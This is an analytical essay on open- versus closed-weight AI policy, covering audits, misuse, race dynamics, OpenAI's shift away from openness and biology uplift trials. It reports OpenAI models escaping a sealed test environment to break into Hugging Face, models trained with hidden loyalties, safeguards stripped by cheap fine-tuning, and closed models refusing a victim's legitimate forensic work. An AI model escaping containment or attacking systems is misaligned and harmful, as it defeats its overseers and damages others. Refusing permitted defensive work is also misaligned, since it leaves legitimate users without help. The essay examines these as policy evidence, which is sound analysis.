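The analogy with software is weaker than the letter suggests. A programmer can read source code line by line and see what it tells the computer to do. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way, so outsiders depend on tests of the model's behaviour and on partial methods for interpreting its insides. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) says open systems are easier to evaluate. They are surely easier to evaluate than closed ones, since someone with the weights can run every test available to a customer and many others, but the task may still be far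 from easy. An outsider who has only the weights also cannot search the training data for the examples that taught a model its hidden loyalty.

Publishing a model's weights puts copies beyond the developer's control, an advantage that is hard to get any other way. The plotter Davidson imagines already has to worry that someone will later test a stored copy of his model. If the weights are public, thousands of people may have a copy, and he cannot delete those copies or quietly replace them with a clean version. Outside auditors could examine a closed model's weights under contract, but the developer would choose the auditors and decide how long they stayed.

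But finding a fault doesn't fix it, because people may go on running the old weights. Many services could also share the same fault. Howard cites a warning by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that licensing would produce a "monoculture" of services that depend on a few companies' models and inherit their weaknesses. A popular open model could do the same if thousands of companies build on it.

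The larger gap follows from Amodei's point that the most dangerous model may be one that nobody publishes. Researchers could study a company's public models for years and learn a lot about its methods, yet miss a secret model it sold to the army. Inspection is therefore a poor check on secret projects, though it works reasonably well for models that companies and governments build from public weights.

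### The same tools for defenders

According to the letter, attackers will use advanced AI regardless of the law, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Howard argues more broadly that most people are not "Bad Guys" and that society is safest when people with all kinds of expertise can use the full power of AI.

The best-known example for this argument is an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts downloadable models. Hugging Face's investigators first tried two closed models, Claude Opus and Fable. In a post that Brookings quotes, the company said that these models "refused a large part of that work" because their safeguards treated analysing an attack the same as launching one. The investigators switched to a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight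 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that Nvidia had compressed. In a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said that the company had contained the attack "very quickly" with GLM-5.2. Brookings says only that the model helped the company work out how the intrusion had happened.

The case is good evidence that a closed model's safeguards can fail a legitimate defender when the defender most needs help. It is consistent with Anthropic's acknowledgement a month earlier that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. The right level of strictness seems hard to find. In June, on Anthropic's understanding, the government took Fable 5 away from its users because someone had got it to find software flaws. In July the same model's safeguards were too strict to let it help the victim of a break-in. Both problems arise because attackers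 and defenders often ask the same questions, and it is not always possible to tell them apart from the question alone.

One case can't show how often this happens, or whether Hugging Face would have failed without open weights. Another closed model might have helped, or Anthropic might have relaxed its safeguards for a customer it could identify as a victim. Hugging Face's business depends on open models and it signed the letter, so it had reason to tell this story, though its account is specific enough for Anthropic to dispute if it was wrong. The attack also doesn't show whether defenders gain more than attackers when a capable model becomes public, since the intruders were a closed developer's models. Ordinary criminals can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did and use it without anyone's permission.

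Whether defence works as a general argument depends on the answer to that last question, and equal tools don't settle it. If a model finds a serious flaw in a widely used program within an hour, an attacker can exploit it the same day. The defenders have to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing, and persuade thousands of organisations to install it, including hospitals with old equipment and no security staff. But defenders can also run the model on their own code before they release it, when no attacker has seen it. Who benefits more will depend on the kind of attack and on whether the defenders have the money and staff to act on what the model finds. Howard is right that well-meaning people outnumber malicious ones, but that helps little if a single successful attacker can do enormous damage.

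### Which capabilities should spread

Howard goes furthest towards openness. He asks "What if everyone got access to the full power of AI?" and compares the idea to universal education and the vote, which elites also once thought too dangerous for ordinary people. He would regulate the use of AI models but not their development. People who misused AI would be liable for the harm. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and in some cases pass an audit first. Society would also protect dangerous equipment directly, which he considers a much smaller job than policing all the world's computers.

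Howard's argument depends on the claim that developing a model is harmless until someone uses it. This was easier to believe in 2023. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, not because a customer misused them. Howard could reasonably reply that running a test is a kind of use, but a law that applied only once a company deployed its model in, say, a hospital or a bank would not have covered the incident.

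Buterin wants some capabilities to spread and others to slow down. In 2023 he called his position "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and preferring those that work without a central authority. Air filters, for example, reduce the spread of a disease whatever its origin, and nobody can use them to infect people. He thinks defence and freedom support each other, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so helped it survive with very little central power.

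Decentralisation can therefore undermine itself, because if wide access made life dangerous enough, frightened people might demand the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, criticises enthusiasts for decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. He says that spreading AI may prevent a dictatorship by the particular group they fear, but that where attack is easier than defence, there is a constant danger of catastrophe and a danger that somebody will offer to protect everyone and then stay in charge for good. This is the most serious difficulty for Howard's position, because it remains even if his goal is right.

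Buterin is just as critical of people who would centralise AI to make it safer, because whoever controls it may be the source of the danger. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. In 2023 he also asked his social media followers whether they would rather give a single body a monopoly on very advanced AI, with a ten-year head start, or delay it by ten years for everyone. The majority chose delay in all nine polls, whichever body he named as the monopolist. These were small polls of people who follow a cryptocurrency founder, so they are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. They do suggest delaying the most dangerous systems for everyone, a policy that the usual argument between openness and control leaves out.

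By 2025 he had worked out what that might involve, starting with legal liability, including for people whose poorly secured equipment an AI takes over. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly digital signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt. Each signature would apply to every chip at once, so the bodies could not keep a favoured army's chips running while shutting down everyone else's.

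The design addresses the worry about favouritism better than the worry about power. Since all three bodies must sign, any one of them could halt most of the world's AI by refusing, and would be tempted to use that as a threat. Buterin presents the scheme as temporary because he expects laptops to lag supercomputers by about five years. Anyone who agrees should use those years to build defences.

Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he rejects "openness at all costs". He most wants more people to be able to do frontier research without joining one of a few secretive companies. This would be compatible with keeping some weights private, but he doesn't say which ones, or who in his research commons would decide. He would need to answer both questions before the commons built anything dangerous. He complained that Anthropic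 "assumed the decision was theirs to make", but a commons that withheld a model would be making the same kind of decision, even if more people took part.

The letter is vaguer than any of the essays. Its signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose prohibition and want protections that respond to demonstrated harms. They name no capability that a developer should hold back. Much of the text is about using cheap, specialised models for everyday work and frontier models only for the problems that need them. Someone could agree with all of that and still think that a few of the most capable models should never be downloadable. Waiting for demonstrated harm also suits open weights badly, because by then the model would already be in circulation and no one could recall it.

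### A veto that released weights remove

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, over what the military could do with its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War* reported that Amodei refused to remove safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The department had insisted on "any lawful use". According to Amodei, officials threatened to drop Anthropic's models, to label the company a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let them compel it to cooperate. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million at stake.

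Had Anthropic published the weights of those models, the department could have downloaded them, trained the safeguards away and carried on without needing to threaten anyone. Anthropic could have banned surveillance in its licence, but to enforce the ban it would have had to learn of a secret programme and persuade a court to stop it. In the scenarios that Forethought fears, a would-be ruler gains power by relying on fewer people who could refuse to help. A developer that keeps its model closed can still refuse, but it permanently loses that ability once it releases the weights. The strongest case against treating open weights as a check on the state is that the state can use them as readily as its critics can, including for mass surveillance, which is exactly the kind of abuse that worries supporters of open weights. Buterin wrote in 2023 that with AI to gather and interpret information,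 a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, might keep tight control over a whole country.

A company's veto has little value once another supplier with a comparable model agrees to the work, because the government can switch suppliers. The competition that protects ordinary customers therefore weakens any one company's refusal, even if every model stays closed. More than 300 employees of Google and OpenAI evidently saw this, because they signed a letter urging their own leaders to "stand together" with Anthropic and refuse the same demands. Good open models weaken a company's refusal further. Sorting through millions of private messages probably doesn't require the best model, so a government could do much of it with one that is already public.

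A veto also depends on the person who holds it. Amodei refused to allow mass domestic surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values. He also refused to allow use in autonomous weapons, but on the grounds that current AI is not reliable enough, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. A more reliable model could remove that objection. Another chief executive might have agreed to both uses from the start.

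Emil Michael, the under-secretary who responded for the department, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the US Military" and said the department would not bend to the whims of a for-profit company. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the claim about personal control is wildly exaggerated. But his underlying objection is nearly the same as the one Konwinski raised over the hidden limits on researchers, that a private company had appointed itself to decide how others may use a foundational technology. It is hard to welcome the company's discretion in one case and condemn it in the other without saying who should make such decisions.

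Congress could make the decision by law instead of leaving it to the company. If it banned mass domestic surveillance by AI, the ban would bind the department whichever model it used and whoever held the weights. Enforcing the ban would still require judges and legislators who could find out what the department was doing and were willing to stop it.

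## What publishing research does to competition between developers

A developer can withhold a model's weights and still publish the research behind it. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. A publication's effect on the balance of power between developers depends on whether it covers capability methods, safety methods, or facts about what a company's systems can do and how the company uses them.

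Publishing ways to make AI more capable, such as a new architecture or a cheaper training procedure, helps rivals catch up. The best-known case is the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. An essay from Chatham House, a British policy institute, cites it as an example of the open culture in which the field developed. OpenAI built its GPT models on this design, which helped it become one of Google's strongest competitors.

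Safety methods are ways of finding or preventing dangerous behaviour. Publishing them does less to change who is ahead, and it makes precautions cheaper for everyone, including a careless developer that would never have funded the research. Some safety methods also make a better product, such as a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably.

Facts about a company's systems don't teach a rival how to build anything. Legislators, courts and journalists need these facts more than they need methods, because they can't restrain a use of AI they have never heard of. Rivals do learn from these facts how far ahead or behind they are, and that may change how much risk they take.

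### Closer rivals and less time for caution

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the long-run effects of openness, with AI at or above human level in mind. Such AI raises the "control problem" of making systems do what their designers intend, and the "political problem" of making sure that the people who control them use them for the common good. He argued that publishing code and scientific ideas makes it less likely that a small group takes all the benefits, but makes the control problem harder.

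If every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mainly from chips and data. More developers can then work close to the frontier, and any one of them will find it harder to dominate. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, gave this reason for the project in a 2015 interview that Bostrom quotes, arguing that if everyone has AI powers, no small set of people can have an "AI superpower".

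The drawback is that a developer with close rivals can't stop without risking being overtaken. Suppose, as Bostrom does, that making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer with a nine-month lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead has to choose between safety and first place. It faces a similar choice if the safe version of its system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one. Having more rivals also makes it more likely that one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder to get them all to agree to wait.

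Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* uses a story to argue that open research lets the most careless person in the world decide how soon a superintelligence is switched on. Dr Good and her team work out how to build one but hold off until they have tested it. They publish their findings, and Dr Amoral downloads them and switches on his own machine. The story assumes that Dr Amoral already has the chips. Few careless individuals could pay for a frontier model today, but a careless company or government might.

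Bostrom's analysis of who would benefit gives less support to advocates of decentralisation. Once methods are public, chips matter more, and the organisations that can buy them are mostly those that already have money and political power. He thought a single company was more likely to gain a huge advantage from a secret breakthrough than from buying up most of the world's computing power. Shared methods would therefore tend to keep influence over AI in line with existing wealth and power. Many people would prefer that to rule by one laboratory, though influence would still be distributed very unequally.

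The effect could reverse if ideas were scarcer than chips. Suppose that advanced AI requires five separate discoveries, and that over some period a large laboratory has a 50% chance of making each one and a small team has a 10% chance. If everyone works in secret, each has to make all five alone. The laboratory's chance of success is then 0.5⁵, about 3%, and the team's is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so the laboratory is 3,125 times as likely to succeed. If four of the five discoveries are public, the chances are 50% and 10%, and the laboratory is only five times as likely to succeed. A small team could then win with one good idea if it had enough chips to use it. That is hard now that a frontier model costs billions of dollars to develop, so shared methods probably help rich latecomers more than small teams.

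Openness might also speed up AI development overall, or slow it down if companies invest less in ideas they can't keep to themselves. Bostrom expected this effect to be modest compared with the effect on the race between developers.

He saw almost no conflict over safety methods. Developers should share them as long as doing so doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful here, because a developer can fool itself about safety more easily than about capability. It's obvious right away when a model can't write working code, but a hidden flaw may go unnoticed for a long time.

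Bostrom tentatively judged the closer race to be a net harm from the standpoint of someone who mainly wants to avoid extinction or another permanent catastrophe. Someone who gives priority to people alive today might reasonably prefer it, because a closer race makes a wide distribution of the benefits more likely, and even a small share of them could be enormous.

### A model of the race

The claim that close competition leads to carelessness has a mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skipping precautions. The model uses these quantities:

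- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds losing to another.

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk to everyone depends only on the winner's precautions. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

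Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In an example with *e* = 1, µ = 2 and five teams, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and all five start at complete safety. If one team lowers *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. A win is worth 1 more to it than a loss, so its expected payoff rises by 0.005. But it also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the one case in five where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. The team still gains 0.003 overall, and every other team has the same incentive, so complete safety is not an equilibrium.

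As *s* falls, winning is worth less because it more often ends in disaster. At *s* = 0.4, the gain from another cut is 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002, which equals the loss, so the teams stop there, with a 60% risk of disaster. The paper's general formula for this risk, 1 − µ/(*en*) when µ is smaller than *en*, gives the same answer.

With two teams, each would have won half the time anyway, so the same cut loses a team 0.005. From the start, this loss cancels the gain, so both teams stay completely safe.

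The danger also depends on what the teams know about one another. For the same values of *e* and µ, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and to hurry if it is ahead and can see a rival close behind. With five teams, learning about the others barely changes the risk in this example, but it raises the risk much more when skill counts for more. At µ = 5, the risk is 17% if each team knows only its own capability and 39% if they all know everyone's.

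Public knowledge of capabilities can, however, be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42% if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, with each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

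The model doesn't include publishing, but it suggests how publishing would affect the danger. Sharing capability methods would bring more teams into the race and narrow the differences between them, raising *n* and lowering µ. Both changes usually increase the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues also recommend sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to build trust, which would lower *e*. When no team knows anyone's capability, the risk depends only on µ/(*en*), so halving both µ and *e* would leave it unchanged. Whether openness makes the race more dangerous therefore depends on whether it narrows leads more than it reduces hostility, which the model can't determine.

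The alarming percentages come from strong assumptions. The model assumes that finishing first decides everything, so a team that comes second can't sell a rival product or repair the damage. An enmity of 1 is extreme, and at *e* = 0.5 the 60% risk for five teams falls to 20%. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams may need some safety just to build an AI that works in the real world. If so, they have less reason to skimp on it. The commenter also suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The model is too optimistic in assuming that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, since real developers may underestimate it.

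### How OpenAI became less open

Bostrom considered a compromise in which a developer publishes freely while powerful AI is far off and stops when it gets close. Early findings would have spread by then anyway, so the developer would lose little by publishing them. But a developer who can stop publishing whenever it likes has not committed to sharing anything later. OpenAI roughly followed this compromise, and its founders discussed it privately within weeks of starting.

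OpenAI's founders were initially worried about Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. According to Fortune (2025), the founders wanted to make the technology open source so that no single company could control it.

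On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, emailed Musk to warn that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might make the world less safe (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, wrote to his colleagues the same day, worried that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought OpenAI need not share the science, to which Musk replied "Yup".

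Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes" (UPI, 2024). When OpenAI (2024) quoted the email to defend itself against Musk, its summary stopped just before those words. Bostrom describes the same incentive. Talented researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, so a laboratory that lets them can hire better people. OpenAI's early openness therefore had a competitive motive as well as a public-spirited one.

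Money soon became a bigger problem than recruitment. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. As a non-profit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors. Altman later testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI says Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control of the board. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who had co-founded OpenAI to stop Google from controlling AI, objected to a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator", as quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

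In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but at first released only a small version. It gave safety as the reason, saying people might use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" (quoted by Chatham House). OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and the complete model that November.

In a February 2023 manifesto quoted by Chatham House, OpenAI wrote that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness" and proposed to "safely share access" instead. The next month, its technical report on GPT-4 described test results and risks but withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method. By then OpenAI was citing competition as well as safety.

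Safety and profit are hard to separate as reasons for secrecy. If Bostrom is right that a developer needs a lead to be careful, then it has a safety reason to hide methods that would help a careless developer catch up. A company that cared only about profit would hide the same methods, so secrecy about capability methods is weak evidence of a developer's motives. Secrecy about safety methods or failed tests would be harder to justify on safety grounds, since other developers could use that information to avoid the same mistakes.

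Although OpenAI has moved towards secrecy, in August 2025 it released the weights of two smaller models under the name gpt-oss. Mistral also started open and then held something back. Chatham House notes that it began in 2023 as an open-source laboratory but kept its Mistral Large model closed early the next year.

Musk sued over OpenAI's change of course. He said he had donated on condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial. Musk's lawyer told the jury that OpenAI had failed to open-source its technology or put safety first, as its founding charter required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer replied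 that there was no record of a promise to open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

The court never decided who was right about that, because the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The cut-off dates for the claims ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 (IBTimes Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*), so in the jury's view any harm to Musk came before OpenAI released GPT-4. Musk said he would appeal.

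The emails are more informative than the verdict. Musk's "Yup" makes it hard to believe that he expected OpenAI to publish everything for ever, although it doesn't show whether he expected a non-profit. The emails also show that OpenAI's founders were thinking about hiring and beating Google from the beginning, not only about safety.

### What companies publish now, and what stays inside

In 2026 the leading closed developers publish a lot about how their released models perform but much less about how they made them. OpenAI and Anthropic release major models with "system cards", which report tests of the model's abilities and dangerous behaviour. They generally don't disclose the number of weights, the full training data, or enough detail about the training procedure for anyone to repeat it. They also publish some safety research, such as Anthropic's work with AE Studio.

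Developers of open models disclose more, such as the weights and design of Kimi K3 or the training data and code of K2 Horizon, a 7-billion-weight model. A developer trying to catch up with the frontier would learn a lot from either release. Finding out whether a model has a dangerous flaw also requires the results of good tests, which weights and training code don't automatically provide.

California requires AI companies to disclose what data goes into training their models, and xAI, the AI company that Musk founded in 2023, asked a court to block the law. A district court refused, and the state has urged a federal appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Musk's complaint that OpenAI should have been open is hard to reconcile with his own company's resistance to a narrower kind of disclosure.

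Companies write system cards mainly for models they release, which leaves a large gap in what outsiders know about models used only internally. Outsiders can't test these models and may not know they exist. An executive who wanted to give such a model a secret loyalty would have fewer people to deceive. Even an honest company could talk itself into believing the model was safe, as Bostrom feared, and no outsider would know enough to disagree.

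A company could narrow this gap without giving away its methods by reporting what its best internal system can do, how much of the company's research that system carries out, and who is allowed to give it instructions. In the race model, this news could still make rivals take more risks, which is a reason to report some of it confidentially to a regulator. The public would then have to trust the regulator, which is a serious drawback for anyone who fears an abusive government more than an abusive company.

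Bostrom also noticed that the more a government knows about a company's capabilities, the better it can judge when to take the company over. But publishing the underlying science and code makes a takeover less useful, because by then many other developers, including some abroad, can do the same work.

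## Misuse, and why released weights cannot be recalled

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the finished model, including any ability it has to help with a crime, and the developer cannot take the weights back. A rival who only reads about a new training method still has to pay for the training.

### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and outsiders soon found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released that August and which had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but every copy of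 the old one would still work.

A closed service usually filters requests and answers, but people running their own copy of a model can switch such filters off. They also commonly fine-tune away the model's own refusals. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open text models altered specifically to disable their safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute found that this can take minutes, as Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. *Beyond the Binary* cites a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change. The clearest harm so far is the production of synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it.

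Keeping the weights private doesn't completely prevent tampering. Gomes also cites researchers who stripped the safeguards from one of OpenAI's closed models through the company's fine-tuning service, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI runs that service, so it can check what customers submit, refuse a job or withdraw the service.

The developer of an open model also loses the ability to monitor how people use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users who want access to advanced capabilities and monitor account activity, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. The Greek news site enikos.gr, summarising a *New York Times* analysis, reported that some suspicious requests seemed to come from state laboratories. If the senders had run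 a model on their own machines, nobody else would have seen those requests, though a cloud host might have noticed if they had rented its service.

Monitoring misses a lot, though. The Irish Times also describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, partly to design explosive devices. Four of those five come from American companies that prohibit such use.

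A developer that regrets a release can ask Hugging Face to remove the file. That would deter casual users, but others could still share copies. In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights soon spread beyond them. Licences are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* mentions reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence forbade it.

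A model's size gives some protection against misuse, because few criminals could afford the hardware to run one like Kimi K3. This protection weakens over time. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to the Stanford figures that Gomes cites. A developer deciding whether to release weights therefore has to consider the hardware and fine-tuning methods that may exist several years later, while a developer selling access can wait to see how they develop.

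### Risk compared with what?

The danger of releasing a model's weights depends on how much risk the release adds. A published encyclopaedia can't be recalled either, but it adds little risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this the *marginal risk*: the extra risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. The paper's 25 authors are mostly academics, but a few worked for companies that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

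Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. For the threat of a beginner trying to make a dangerous virus, they would look like this:

1. Specify the threat: who the attacker is, what they want to make and what they already know.
2. Estimate the risk without open models, when the attacker has textbooks, search engines and closed chatbots.
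3. Examine existing defences, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.
4. Produce evidence of how much the released weights add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, from scams to bioweapons, and found that most studies had not established the marginal risk. For instance, showing that a chatbot will describe something dangerous does not establish marginal risk if nobody checks whether a search engine would have found the same description.

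"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in some areas, including the automated search for software flaws, because defenders had coped with earlier tools of that kind. That judgement has needed new evidence since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the paper's six-step framework for assessing risk is still a sensible way to collect it.

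One weakness of the framework is that somebody has to choose the baseline. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by a tenth over the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, yet the risk ends up 2.6 times what it was at the start. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, therefore think researchers should disregard whether another group would soon publish the same thing, and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems right for a regulator, who can affect all ten releases. A single developer can't undo what others have already published, but it can avoid justifying its own release by what they might publish next year.

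### What beginners managed in a laboratory

Early in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. This result didn't settle whether such a model could help someone with no laboratory experience.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly chose 77 who could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic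 sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants had to work out the procedures themselves, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI. The developers' safety filters were off, so the AI users were in roughly the position of someone running an open model without safeguards.

Four of the AI users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the others (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI making beginners anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. Two more successes among the AI users would have put them ahead.

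The interval is this wide because the work was harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds.

Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI users were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. More of them managed to grow cells (69% against 55%, which just misses the usual standard of statistical significance), and they did so about six days sooner on average. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what beginners could do, but weak evidence against a moderate effect.

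One of the trial's researchers wrote in METR's post that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. Forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

The models helped far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult written and programming problems in biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did better alone than beginners did using them.

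One explanation for the gap is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire only through hands-on practice. Consistent with this, participants in the laboratory rated YouTube as more useful than any of the AI models. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the trial's chat logs and notebooks. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 AI users as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that the rest lacked manual skill. However, many had then used the wrong materials, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and the success rate among them was 41%. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

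This makes the trial less reassuring about current models, although we can't tell how many more people would have succeeded with better advice, because some who failed at the planning stage might also have failed at the lab work. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is a poor safeguard.

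The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't need to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, not as parts of one project. Forecasters seem to expect such obstacles to matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

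These experiments compare AI with the internet, so they don't measure the marginal risk of releasing weights. Measuring that would require comparing an unguarded model that anyone can use with the guarded models already available. Safeguards were not very effective in 2025, when about 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite them. If closed models provide such information that readily, releasing an equally capable open model adds little risk, though it will add more as closed developers tighten their safeguards.

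Models built for biological research may be a greater concern than chatbots. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that chatbots' net effect on biological risk was still relatively limited, but that this could change with such specialised models, according to enikos.gr. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that these models have already designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that a fairly lightweight model can be enough for this kind of work. An attacker would therefore not need many accelerators to run one.

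### Attackers and defenders with the same tool

In their July 2026 letter, Microsoft and other companies treat broad access as good for defence. Whether they are right depends on the *offence-defence balance*, that is, whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more once many people have it.

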